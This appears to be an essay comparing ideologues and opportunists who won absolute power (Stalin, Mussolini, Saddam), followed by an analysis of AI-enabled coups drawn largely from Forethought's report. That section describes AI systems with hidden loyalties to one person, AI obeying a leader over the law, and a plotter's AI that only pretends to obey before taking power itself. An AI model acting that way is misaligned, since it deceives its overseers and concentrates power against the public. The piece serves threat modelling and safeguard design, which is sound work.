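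The strongest evidence that Stalin put power first comes from his dealings with other Communists. In the mid-1920s he sided with Bukharin against party members who wanted to industrialise quickly by taking more from the peasants. After defeating them he adopted a harsher version of their policy. In 1937–38 his police shot about 680,000 people, including most of the central committee elected in 1934 and many senior army officers. These killings weakened the Soviet Union against Germany but left no one able to challenge him.

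Someone who sincerely believed in socialism and feared its enemies might have ordered the same killings as Stalin. He argued that these enemies would fight harder as socialism came closer to victory, which gave him a reason to see any critic as a traitor. In private letters he described opponents as saboteurs and conspirators, much as Soviet newspapers did. It is therefore hard to tell whether he killed people because he believed in the conspiracies, or whether wanting them dead led him to that belief.

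The World Socialist Web Site (2015), a Trotskyist publication hostile to Kotkin's book, uses some of his own evidence against him. Kotkin found that Stalin had plagiarised two theoretical works, one of them in 1906–07. This damages Stalin's reputation as a thinker, but it is little evidence of insincerity, since many sincere people borrow their ideas. When he copied the earlier work, Marxist theory was also more likely to get him exiled to Siberia than to bring him high office.

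A better objection is that the records may be misleading. Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Just like that*, warns that Stalin often set out to mislead the public and that even his personal archive is polished enough to count as "a work of art". If he arranged his papers for posterity, they cannot prove that he was sincere. He would have had less control over the letters and minutes that many other people kept, but his colleagues believed in the doctrine or feared him, so he had reason to talk like a Marxist in front of them too.

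Stalin's actions after 1945 support Kotkin. With Germany defeated and no rival left at home, Stalin kept the collective farms and helped impose similar economies on Eastern Europe. In his seventies he spent much time correcting drafts of an economics textbook, and in 1952 he published a long essay on how buying and selling would eventually disappear under communism. A reputation as a theorist helped to justify his rule, but a cynic could have left the work to a ghostwriter. Stalin seems to have believed in the doctrine and trusted nobody else to carry it out.

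### Mussolini: from socialism to the bargains of 1922

Benito Mussolini changed his doctrine more openly than either of them. Before the First World War he was a revolutionary socialist and a fierce opponent of the Church, and from 1912 he edited the Socialist Party's newspaper. In October 1914 he came out in favour of entering the war, which the party opposed, and it expelled him. He started his own paper, *Il Popolo d'Italia*, with money from industrialists who wanted Italy to fight, and later from France.

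Mussolini may have been sincere about the war. He served for seventeen months, until an explosion badly wounded him in February 1917. According to Smid, his paper changed during the war from a socialist daily into one for "fighters and producers". Some left-wing radicals shifted in a similar way. These were syndicalists, who wanted trade unions to overthrow capitalism and run the economy, and many hoped that war would bring on a revolution. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, Renzo De Felice, Mussolini's main Italian biographer, thought syndicalism was the most important influence on Mussolini's development.

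Conviction explains less of what Mussolini did next. In 1919 the new Fascist movement called for a republic, heavy taxes on capital and the confiscation of Church property. It won fewer than 5,000 votes in Milan that November and no seats in parliament. Fascist squads then began attacking socialists and trade unions, often with landowners' money. In 1921 Mussolini entered parliament on a list backed by the liberal prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, and in September 1922 he dropped his opposition to the monarchy. He kept his nationalism and his taste for violence but abandoned almost everything that would have frightened the people who could put him in office.

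In October 1922 Mussolini negotiated with several politicians at once while Fascists prepared to march on Rome. Three former prime ministers, including Giolitti, wanted to return to office, but each preferred Mussolini to one of his old rivals, according to IGBIS's *Historiography & Perspectives*. The king refused to use the army against the marchers and asked Mussolini to form a government. Some historians call the march choreography. But Fascists already controlled many provinces, according to Oxford University Press (2022), which quotes one of their leaders, Italo Balbo, boasting that "The prefect does what I tell him." Mussolini needed both the threat of the march and the deals with politicians, since the army could probably have stopped the marchers if the king had ordered it to.

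By 1927 Mussolini had banned other parties and had little to fear from voters, but he still didn't return to the programme of 1919. Though he had once been an enemy of the Church, in 1929 he signed a treaty that made Catholicism the state religion. Even then he was not secure enough for his conduct to show what he really wanted, because the king remained head of state. In July 1943, after a series of defeats, the king dismissed him and had him arrested. The bargains that got Mussolini into office had left the king able to remove him, so he never held absolute power.

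German troops freed Mussolini in September 1943 and put him in charge of a puppet state in northern Italy. There he declared a republic and announced plans to give workers a share in running their companies, ideas he had dropped for twenty years. Perhaps he had never given them up, or perhaps he was trying to win over workers now that the king and most of the old elite had deserted him.

### Saddam Hussein on tape

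Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, recorded thousands of meetings and telephone calls, partly so that he could hold subordinates to what they had told him. He did not expect outsiders to hear the tapes, which American forces captured in 2003. Woods, Palkki and Stout published a selection of transcripts, mostly on war and foreign policy, in *The Saddam Tapes*.

Political scientists have since used software to compare 58,000 words of his private talk with 330,000 words of his public speeches and interviews from 1977 to 2000. The software counted words that indicate how hostile a speaker thinks others are, how hostile his own conduct is, how much control he thinks he has, and how far he sees things in black and white. The researchers scored his views in general and of the United States, Iran and Israel, which gave sixteen comparisons. In thirteen, his private and public scores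 were on the same side of the average for world leaders, and in thirteen they were within one standard deviation of each other.

Saddam was about as hostile in private as in public. The biggest difference was that he talked to his colleagues in less absolute terms, as most politicians probably do. In private, he also described the United States as somewhat less hostile.

At an ordinary speaking pace, 58,000 words amount to about six and a half hours, while the archive has some 2,300 tapes on which Saddam is a main speaker. The published transcripts also leave out passages that the editors thought rambling or unimportant. Saddam may also have been performing for his advisers, though they were not always passive. Pipes's *Do Tyrants Heed Their Minions* describes a recording of a July 1986 meeting at which they spoke their minds to him.

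Even a perfect match would not show that he believed in Ba'athism, his party's doctrine, which called for a single, secular and socialist Arab state. A gangster who thinks everyone is out to get him would score as highly for hostility as a sincere Arab nationalist. To learn whether he believed in the doctrine, historians need to look at occasions when it conflicted with his hold on power.

In 1978–79, Iraq and Syria, ruled by rival branches of the Ba'ath party, were negotiating a union. The union would have brought Arab unity closer but might have placed Saddam below the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad. Saddam took over the presidency in July 1979, accused colleagues of plotting with Syria, and had more than twenty of them shot. The union never took place. He could have told himself that Arab unity had to wait until Iraq could lead it, but he gave up the party's central aim when it threatened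 his position.

During the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein added "God is great" to the flag of Iraq, a secular state, and from 1993 he promoted Koranic teaching and restricted alcohol. Historians who have studied the captured Iraqi records disagree about whether he became more devout or wanted to take religious support away from his enemies.

Saddam could calculate coolly about means. In a wartime conversation in *The Saddam Tapes*, he said that repeatedly threatening to bomb an enemy could achieve more than bombing him, according to Maclean's review of the book. But PRI's *Tapes Reveal a Merciless, Fearful Saddam Hussein* (2013) describes him as fearing his enemies more than he understood them and making huge miscalculations. After invading Kuwait in 1990, he refused to leave even as a much stronger coalition assembled against him. The policy harmed him, but it is poor evidence of belief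 because he seems to have misjudged what the United States would do.

As a young man, Saddam risked his life for the Ba'ath party by taking part in a 1959 attempt to kill Iraq's ruler. He may have believed in the party's doctrine then, and he seems to have remained sincerely hostile to Israel and Iran. But once in power he treated the doctrine as something he could rewrite, which makes him closer to an opportunist than Hitler or Stalin was.

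### Fixed ends and flexible means

Hitler and Stalin both held to fixed goals but were flexible about how to reach them. They made a pact in 1939, and Hitler attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later. After Germany attacked, Stalin made peace with the Russian Orthodox Church. Rulers like these are still ideologues, and are opportunists only in how they pursue their goals.

Bullock called the combination of consistent aims and opportunist tactics a classic recipe for success in foreign affairs. A leader who knows what he wants can wait for a useful accident and recognise it when it happens. Bullock contrasted Hitler with Mussolini, who grabbed at every chance but never combined even his successes into a coherent policy. Fixed aims can also hold a movement together when it has little to offer. The New York Review of Books credits Hitler with keeping the radical right from splintering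 in the lean years after his failed coup of 1923, and suggests that probably no one else could have done it.

Combining fixed ends with flexible means does not guarantee victory. Trotsky was as committed a Marxist as Stalin and could be just as practical, as when he recruited thousands of the tsar's former officers to lead the Red Army. Stalin beat him largely by controlling party appointments. Most believers who bargained skilfully and still lost left no state archive, so nobody knows how many there were.

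Historians also risk defining the flexible believer by his success. They praise his tactical skill if he makes a deal and wins, but may call him naive if he makes a similar deal and loses, and they call him rigid if he refuses the deal and loses. To avoid this, they would have to judge each contender's flexibility by the decisions he made before the outcome was clear.

Historians can also make a leader's goals look fixed by describing them loosely. Bullock summed up Hitler's purpose as extending his own and German power, which an ordinary nationalist dictator might have wanted too. Hitler's more specific aims, such as settling Germans on conquered Soviet land and removing the Jews, mark him out as an ideologue. Mussolini's goals look much more consistent if historians reduce them to national greatness than if they include everything he demanded in 1919.

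Holding on to power may require different qualities from winning it. Hitler's aims made a war with the Soviet Union very likely, and that war destroyed him. Francisco Franco, whose doctrine was vaguer, stayed out of the Second World War and ruled Spain until he died in 1975. Stalin, like Hitler, had fixed aims, but he was more willing to stop when a conquest became too dangerous, and he died in office. So flexibility seems to help a believer stay in power only if he is willing to postpone the goal itself.

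### When belief follows power

None of the three tests shows whether a ruler held his beliefs before he won power. A contender may take up a doctrine because it helps him, repeat it for years, and end up believing it, as Castro probably did with communism. He will then defend it in private, make sacrifices for it and carry it out once his power is secure, so he will pass every test even though he won power as an opportunist.

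In Bullock's opportunist account, Hitler was a skilled actor who began to fail when he came to believe in his own myth instead of manipulating it. According to The New York Review of Books, Bullock eventually quoted Nietzsche's remark that people believe whatever they see others strongly believe. A leader who watches crowds respond to his certainty may become convinced too.

Power makes it easier for a ruler to believe what suits him. Subordinates who fear him tell him that his ideas are working, and those who disagree lose their jobs or their lives. He also has strong reasons to believe whatever excuses his crimes. A man who has ordered thousands of executions will be more comfortable thinking that the victims were traitors. And a ruler gives up nothing by believing a doctrine that makes his own rule an article of faith, as Nazism did.

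Rulers who come to believe their doctrines after taking power can make ideologues seem to win more often than they do. Suppose three of ten new rulers believe in their doctrines when they take power, and four of the other seven come to believe afterwards. A historian who reads the papers they produced in office will find seven believers and may conclude that ideologues win 70% of the time, although only 30% of the winners were believers when conviction could have helped them win.

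Historians can partly avoid the error by looking at what a ruler said and risked before he had much to gain. Stalin spent years in prison and exile for a party that seemed unlikely to rule. Hitler was already calling for the removal of the Jews in 1919–20, when he was an unknown agitator in a tiny party, though the army had just trained him as a propagandist and he had found that such speeches pleased audiences. Early sacrifice is not conclusive either. Mussolini went to prison as a socialist in 1911, when he was equally far from power, but left the cause three years later.

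A belief that grew out of a ruler's interests should weaken when those interests change. Stalin kept his collective farms and Hitler his racial laws long after a pure power-seeker could have dropped them, whereas Saddam abandoned his commitment to Arab unity almost as soon as it threatened him. Al-Sharaa has not yet had to choose between moderation and power, because most of what he has given up since 2016 has also made him more powerful.

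## Who could use advanced AI to take absolute power

Nobody has yet used advanced AI to take absolute power, so the evidence about who could do so comes from threat modelling. Researchers suppose that AI reaches a given level of ability, then ask who would control it and what could still stop that person. They can identify a danger this way before anyone exploits it, but they cannot measure how often people would try or succeed.

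Every known absolute ruler has needed many people to obey him. Hitler and Stalin could not have killed millions without police, clerks and railway workers. Advanced AI might let a ruler do without such people. Much of what is known about how ideologues win concerns their hold over followers, so it might apply less to a ruler who doesn't need them.

### Replacing supporters with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this possibility in the most detail. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. They wrote that such AI would have to be far more capable than the systems of the time, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five to ten years. They estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or even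 billions of copies of such a system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

They think the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most advanced systems). These people already control AI systems or armed forces, whereas a rebel leader would have to build or steal them.

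Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup easier. One is that governments, armies and companies may replace staff with AI systems that obey a single leader. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds and officials sometimes leak illegal orders to journalists, but AI systems that put one person's instructions above the law would do neither. A president might demand such obedience from military AI by arguing that he is the lawful commander, and an army that feared losing a war might deploy the systems before better safeguards were ready.

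AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, seeming to serve an institution while really serving one person. Executives at AI companies would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the research and few employees can see what is happening. An army could then buy AI systems without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis.

A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI much better than everyone else's. Rising costs could leave only one or two companies able to compete, or a government could merge competing companies into a single project. Inside a project, security rules may keep powerful systems from most employees but not from the chief executive, who could use them for political strategy or propaganda even if no army had bought AI weapons. The chief executive could also give the systems hidden loyalties that outside auditors with weaker AI would miss.

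A plotter might not need to control a whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene. Established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That loyalty and mutual trust would not protect a government from machines that obeyed someone else.

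Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the risk alarmingly high, but each route to power they describe depends on conditions that may not hold. Armies test equipment before relying on it, and methods for detecting hidden loyalties in AI systems should improve. A plotter's own AI could also be only pretending to obey him, in which case it might help him take power and then take it from him.

### Loyalty in large and small plots

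In the civil wars and revolutions that scholars have studied, believers' main advantage was in recruiting and keeping committed followers. This advantage matters less if a contender needs fewer people.

Suppose a plot fails if any member betrays it. Each believer has a 99% chance of staying loyal, and each member who joined for money has a 95% chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that members decide independently. The chance that nobody betrays the plot is then the product of the members' individual chances of staying loyal.

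| Members | Plot of believers holds | Plot of hirelings holds | Believers' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 62 times |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 1.2 times |

A small difference in members' loyalty is decisive in a plot of 100 people but hardly matters in a plot of five. A person acting alone with obedient machines has no accomplices to betray him, so ideological belief would not make him any safer from betrayal.

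Assuming that members act independently probably exaggerates believers' advantage in large plots. Real conspirators watch one another, and one arrest may cause the rest to run or confess. In the extreme case where all members always stay or leave together, a plot of any size would have a 99% or 95% chance of holding. Real plots can also survive some betrayals. But as long as members decide at least partly for themselves, belief helps less as the number of people falls.

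The number of people a plot needs could greatly affect what kind of person wins. Suppose that an ideologue leads one plot in ten, with believers as members, that opportunists and hirelings make up the rest, and that every plot that holds together succeeds. Ideologues would lead about 87% of the successful plots if each plot needed 100 people, but only 12% if each needed five, which is close to their 10% share of all plots.

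Opportunists would also lose an advantage. In ordinary politics they can form alliances that a doctrine would forbid, but someone with an army of machines has less need of allies and would not have to keep his promises to them. Forethought points out that a successful plotter could replace even his closest supporters with AI. Walter expects believers in the ranks of rebel groups to hold a leader to his doctrine, but believers could no longer do this once AI had replaced them.

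All this applies only once AI can do the supporters' work. Until then, a contender needs engineers, officers or voters to gain control of such systems. Conviction and flexibility still help him win them over, as they did in the past.

### Who would be likelier to try

If AI makes followers less important, the kind of person who wins absolute power will depend more on who tries to take it. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics are more likely than other people to try, because they are certain that their victory would bring about an ideal society and they despise the compromises of democratic politics. Althaus and colleagues think fanatics would also be better at seizing power, because they are dedicated, cooperate closely with one another and readily use terror.

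They support this argument with history. Most fanatics who came to power, such as Lenin and Mao, did so through a coup or revolution, and Hitler attempted a coup before he took office legally. But these examples include only fanatics who won, so they do not show how often fanatics succeed when they try, or whether opportunists succeed less often.

Having fewer moral limits should help fanatics against decent rivals but not much against ruthless ones. Althaus and colleagues contrast fanatics with very kind people, who would hardly ever attempt a coup and would probably carry one out badly. An opportunist who is willing to kill for power does not have these disadvantages.

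Ideologues and opportunists may differ more clearly in their attitudes to risk, though Althaus and colleagues mention fanatics' tolerance of risk only in passing. An opportunist wants to enjoy power himself, so an attempt that ends in prison or death is worth nothing to him. An ideologue may think even a small chance of establishing the right society justifies the danger.

Suppose that a head of state values his present position at 50 and absolute power at 100, and would be left with nothing if he tried to seize it and failed. An opportunist in this position would try only if his chance of success were above 50%. An ideologue who values the triumph of his doctrine at a further 400 would try at anything above 10%. With these invented numbers, only ideologues would make attempts at odds between 10% and 50%, and most of those attempts would fail. Opportunists would start trying once AI made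 success more likely than not, and might act sooner if they feared someone else was about to win.

Althaus and colleagues accept that AI could lead more kinds of people to plot coups, because it might allow coups that involve a lot of manipulation and little bloodshed. They conclude that fanatics, and people with traits such as psychopathy, might be only "somewhat more likely" to attempt coups than other people.

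The share of winners who are ideologues depends on how much more likely they are than opportunists to try. In the example of five-person plots, suppose there is one ideologue for every nine opportunists among the people able to start one. If ideologues are one and a half times as likely to try, they will make up 17% of the winners. If they are three times as likely, they will make up 29%. Either way, they would be a minority unless they were more common among those able to start a plot.

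### Fanatics' weaknesses

Althaus and colleagues also give several reasons why fanatics may lose, beginning with their poor starting position. They count only three authoritarian states with clearly fanatical governments (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. The leading AI companies are mostly American, and Althaus and colleagues think it almost impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up.

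That is good evidence about existing regimes, though a regime that could not build advanced AI might still steal it. It is much weaker evidence about individuals, because a fanatic who became president of a leading country, or who ran one of its AI projects, would start from the strongest position in the world.

Fanatics also struggle to build coalitions, since they see rival doctrines as evil and moderates as weak or corrupt. Their threats may be easier to believe than their promises, because people they regard as enemies expect them to break any agreement eventually. They can still cooperate when it suits them, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years. AI would make coalitions inside a country less necessary, but a ruler without a decisive strategic advantage would still have to deal with foreign powers.

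Dogmatism leads to bad decisions. Islamic State wasted resources defending Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. Althaus and colleagues also attribute the failure of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme partly to its rejection of "Jewish physics". Yet Germany built the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, because their rulers allowed practical thinking in fields that mattered for power.

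Advanced AI could either worsen or offset the weakness of dogmatic rulers. A ruler who insists that his AI systems share his worldview may get poor advice and lose to rivals whose systems are built to be accurate. But an AI system might repeat his doctrine to him while basing its plans on evidence. The ruler would then have competent plans without having to think flexibly himself. People much less skilful than Hitler could combine fixed ends with flexible means, which Bullock thought so effective in Hitler's early career.

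### How people reach these positions

Nobody knows how many of the people who run governments, armies and AI companies are ideologues. Althaus and colleagues estimate from surveys that perhaps 6–12% of the world's population could count as fanatics, and they call the figure highly uncertain. The share among leaders could be much higher or lower, because elections, armies and companies select people in different ways.

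Election candidates have to appeal to many people who disagree with one another. This should favour those who adapt what they say to their audience, as the research on self-monitoring suggests. A candidate who first has to win over committed party activists may do better by having strong convictions, or by faking them convincingly. Elections also let voters remove a leader, which limits the damage from a bad choice. Forethought worries that an elected leader could use loyal AI in government to gradually weaken that check, for example by enforcing laws selectively against opponents.

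Officers in professional armies usually spend decades obeying orders before they command large forces. In a democracy, an officer who openly wanted to remake society would probably not get that far, so an ideologue would have to hide his beliefs for most of his career. An army that serves a doctrine, like Iran's Revolutionary Guards, favours ideologues. In either kind of army, a ruler who fears a coup may prefer careerists.

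Boards or owners choose most chief executives and care about profits, growth and the ability to recruit good staff. In the studies of people at work, sociable, energetic people tended to gain power, but that reveals little about their beliefs. Founders differ because nobody selected them to lead, and some have kept enough votes to stop shareholders from replacing them.

AI companies publish aims that go beyond profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised in its 2018 charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. Both sincere and insincere leaders would have reason to publish such statements, which help attract staff and reassure governments.

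Early sacrifice is also weaker evidence of ideological commitment among founders of AI companies than among revolutionaries such as Stalin. Starting an AI company has involved hard work and financial risk, but it has also offered the chance of great wealth and influence, which would attract both ideologues and opportunists.

### Votes and boards at AI companies

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so it has disclosed its rules on control in detail. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that the company created five classes of shares and offered only one to the public.

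According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control Founder LLC, which owns a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority of the founders decides, four people can outvote all the other shareholders. Financial Express puts each founder's own holding at about 1.6% of the votes, so none of them, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, can control the company through votes alone.

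The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic intends the trust to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, and they have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to work through the directors it appoints.

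The trust is therefore a check on the chief executive, but a slow one, because trustees would have to learn that something was wrong, agree to act, and perhaps replace directors who disagreed. Twelve people, the five trustees and seven founders, would hold most of the formal power over the company. Anthropic told investors that its structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors, and that the trust and the founders might have different interests from shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

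Control is more concentrated at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes. He and Anthropic's founders must still obey the law, and governments can regulate or prosecute both companies. But Meta's other shareholders cannot outvote him if they come to distrust his plans for AI.

The dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 showed that formal power may not be enough. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then lost their seats. The staff decided the outcome because the company could not work without them.

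If AI systems did most of a company's research, employees would have much less influence over such a dispute. A chief executive could ignore staff who objected to his plans, but the board could also dismiss him without worrying that employees would leave with him. The result would depend on whether the AI systems obeyed the board or the chief executive. Voting rules determine who may lawfully give orders, but they help against a determined plotter only if the company's AI systems and computers are set up to follow them.

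### Safeguards that work whatever the motive

Ideologues and opportunists are so hard to tell apart that safeguards should not depend on doing so. Screening candidates for extreme beliefs would miss a person who wanted only power. Threats of punishment would deter an opportunist who had a comfortable life to lose, but might not deter someone prepared to die for a cause. Offering a leader money and immunity to step down might likewise fail with an ideologue. Measures that deny everyone the means to seize power avoid this problem.

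Forethought recommends several measures of this kind:

- Governments should make sure that no single person can command enough military AI for a coup. Large operations could need approval from several officials, or each officer could control only a small group of machines.
- Armies should buy AI systems from several independent developers, so that one developer's hidden loyalties would not affect all their weapons.
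- AI companies should train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties or get around security.
- Outside auditors should examine AI systems, their training data and the code used to train them, with enough access to detect loyalties that ordinary testing would miss.
- Companies should tell employees, auditors and legislators what their most powerful systems can do, and give several groups access to them.

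These measures reduce the power of a believer and a cynic equally. They also preserve part of the protection that human followers provide now, since several people would have to cooperate before anyone could use overwhelming force. But the loyalty example suggests that if a coup needed the approval of many officials, a united group of believers would be more likely to get it than hirelings would. Officials should therefore come from different parties and institutions, so that no single doctrine is likely to unite them.

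Some safeguards would do more to stop people who have no fixed plan. Forethought thinks many potential plotters are "opportunistic", meaning they would act only if they happened to get an easy opportunity. Preventing such opportunities might stop most coup attempts, even if a determined person could still remove the safeguards. Both ideologues and opportunists can be opportunistic in this sense. In the risk example, though, the ideologue would act on a much smaller chance of success, so safeguards would have to reduce the odds much further to stop him.

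Safeguards must be difficult for a determined leader to remove by himself if they are to stop him. A president cannot change a supplier's contract terms alone, and a legislature can resist losing its right to inspect military AI. Efficient safeguards are also harder to abolish, because a leader cannot easily claim that they slow important work.

An AI system that refuses illegal orders needs some way to decide what is illegal, which is difficult in a constitutional crisis, when the courts and the president may disagree. If the system defers to one side, that side gains a great deal of power. Forethought suggests testing AI systems on very large numbers of unusual cases before governments rely on them, but admits that no test will cover everything.

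Sharing access can be dangerous too, because terrorists could misuse some of the same abilities that a plotter would want. Forethought would share strategic planning abilities widely, give hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, and keep weapons research under the supervision of several government bodies. Anthropic took a similar approach to hacking in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. It did not release the model to the public but gave selected organisations, including Apple and JP Morgan Chase, access for defensive work. This gave defenders time to fix their systems, but it also let one private company decide who got protection first.

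Leaders who could block these safeguards are most likely to accept them while they are still unsure who will have the strongest AI. A president, a general and a chief executive each have reason to fear that one of the others will take power, whatever their own plans for it. This argument is weakest for someone who already expects to win. It may also fail with a fanatic who refuses any limit on his cause, even one that would restrain his enemies.

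## How far each kind of winner would revise its goals

If somebody gains absolute power, the harm depends partly on whether his goals can change. A cruel or foolish programme does less lasting damage if the ruler, or whoever follows him, can drop it.

### Persuasion, adaptation and succession

A regime can change course in three ways. The ruler may be persuaded by argument, evidence or experience to want something different. He may adapt, changing a policy that isn't working while keeping his goals. Or he may die or lose office and be succeeded by someone with other goals.

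Adaptation changes a ruler's policies but not his final goals, though these changes can matter enormously to the people he rules. Outsiders can easily mistake it for persuasion, since both produce the same new policy. The difference usually shows only when the pressure on the ruler ends, because one who adapted then has reason to return to his old policy.

An opportunist can drop a doctrine without losing anything he values, but his final goals change only if he stops wanting power for himself or comes to want something else more.

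### Whether fanatics would change their minds

Some writers on AI hope that a powerful system would act on what its owner would want if he knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the person he wished to be, rather than on his immediate wishes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early version of this for humanity as a whole. A related proposal is the "long reflection", in which people would deliberate before taking any irreversible step. If either approach worked on a bad ruler, his goals might improve without anyone having to defeat him.

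*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that neither learning more nor becoming the person he wishes to be would work well for revising a fanatic's goals. A fanatic thinks that a scripture, a party or a leader has already given him the truth, so he sees no reason why learning more should change his mind. The person he wishes to be may be more devout and have fewer doubts. When the facts conflict with his beliefs, he may try to change the world to fit them. Yigal Amir, who murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently acted partly to make predictions in the Torah come true.

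Althaus and colleagues imagine the leader of a theocracy who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his interests as he saw them might spare him this and reshape the world to match his faith. Giving the AI fixed moral principles would avoid the problem only if the leader did not choose them.

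Althaus and colleagues expect fanatics to try to lock in their values and eliminate dissent. A fanatic who is certain of his doctrine also has reason to guard it against his own later doubts, which he would see as weakness or temptation.

This argument relies on how fanatics have behaved so far, usually among fellow believers who would punish them for doubting. Nobody has seen how a fanatic would think after decades of safety and good information, without such people around. Althaus and colleagues accept that many fanatics could eventually reform. They also mention Yudkowsky's more hopeful thought experiment, in which a terrorist group able to build a safe superintelligence would need enough humility to see that it should not simply give the AI a list of commandments. They reply that the group could steal the technology without becoming humble.

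A stronger reply is that believers can argue about a doctrine without giving it up. Most doctrines leave room for interpretation, so a reformer can quote the founding texts and present a change as a return to them. HTS, for example, moderated in Idlib without renouncing Islam. But hardliners can also use the same texts to make a regime harsher.

Some doctrines also promise results that people can check. Marxists said that common ownership would make workers better off, so a famine on collective farms counted against the policy by their own standard. Nazism promised the supremacy of one race, so the suffering of other races did not count as a failure. Nobody alive can check a promise of paradise after death. Rulers whose doctrines promise human welfare in this life should therefore be easier to persuade, though they can still blame failures on saboteurs, as Stalin did.

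How readily a ruler would change his mind depends greatly on how certain he is. Suppose he is 99.9% sure that a policy works, and he receives a warning that would be eight times as likely if the policy were failing. He should still be about 99.2% sure. Four independent warnings of this kind should lower his confidence to about 20%. If he had started out 100% sure, no number of warnings would move him. Althaus and colleagues call someone who holds Nazi beliefs without complete certainty a "Bayesian Nazi", and think he could still change his mind.

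Their argument is therefore strongest against people who are completely certain and applies much less to ideologues such as Martin Luther King Jr. It is hard to tell how many of the rulers who sound certain really are, because admitting doubt in public would weaken them.

### Whether opportunists would leave room for others

An opportunist's goals cover little beyond his own position and pleasures. Althaus and colleagues think most people who are not fanatics stop once they have enough, and that selfish desires need fewer resources than moral ones. They suggest most people with purely selfish wishes would be happy with a galaxy or two. A fanatic who wants the whole universe to obey his doctrine would leave nothing for anyone else.

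Selfish people should also be easier to bargain with. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* gives the example of a selfish person who owns AI systems and trains them in ways that make them suffer, assuming that such systems can suffer. People who care about the suffering could pay him to use a slightly less efficient method that caused much less of it. They would find it much harder to make a deal with someone who thought the suffering was good.

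But a bargain requires the other side to have something the ruler wants and cannot take. If he had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody would have such a thing, so other people's values would survive only if he was indifferent to them or felt generous.

Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that callous people often treat others badly to get something. A world leader with advanced technology and abundant resources would have less to gain from mistreating people, so he might behave better once his power was secure.

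Holden Karnofsky, an AI strategy researcher, disagrees. In an interview quoted in *Two sources of human misalignment*, he says there is no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after becoming rich or powerful. A comment on the same post adds that new technology does not reliably make people more moral. For example, factory farming made meat cheaper but did more moral harm than earlier farming.

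Davidson is probably right about cruelty that serves a purpose, but an opportunist could still be dangerous, partly because he may never ask whether his goals are good. Critics can hold an ideologue to the idea of good he has committed himself to, but someone who wants only to stay in power has made no such commitment. Even ordinary people often care little about correcting their beliefs. Althaus and colleagues cite a study in which about 20% of people in Western countries leaned against the view that beliefs should change with the evidence.

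An opportunist may never feel safe. A palace and a fortune satisfy a desire for comfort, but no amount of surveillance eliminates the risk of a plot. If he cares only about keeping his position, he has a reason to go on removing even very small threats. Leaving other people free to live as they like would then seem an unnecessary risk, so his narrow goals could still lead to total control.

Finally, he may enjoy cruelty or making people submit. *Two sources of human misalignment* says that some people with such urges would get rid of them if they could, while others endorse them and see empathy as weakness. Reflection would help only the first group. A ruler who wants to dominate people also cannot be bought off with wealth, because he wants their obedience.

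### Lenin's retreat of 1921

From 1918 the Bolsheviks seized surplus grain from peasants to feed the cities and the army. Peasants grew less and revolted, and in March 1921 sailors at the Kronstadt naval base mutinied. That month Lenin replaced the seizures with a tax and let peasants sell what was left. His New Economic Policy later also allowed private traders and small private firms.

Lenin (1921), in *The New Economic Policy And The Tasks Of The Political Education Departments*, told party workers that the party had suffered a worse defeat on the economic front than any the civil war generals had inflicted on it. He admitted that the new policy meant "reverting to capitalism to a considerable extent". He used the party's own doctrine to defend the policy, arguing that its programme treated economic growth as vital and that the seizures had held that growth back. He also pointed out that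 the party had already taken a more cautious line in April 1918, before the civil war drove it to attempt communism directly.

Lenin presented the New Economic Policy as a tactic. His notes for a speech on it, published as *The New Economic Policy and the Tasks of Political Education Workers* (1924), include the phrase "Defeat and retreat—for a new advance." He told his audience to govern with a firmer hand than the capitalists had. The party kept its monopoly of power and its control of large industry, and in 1921 it banned organised factions among its own members.

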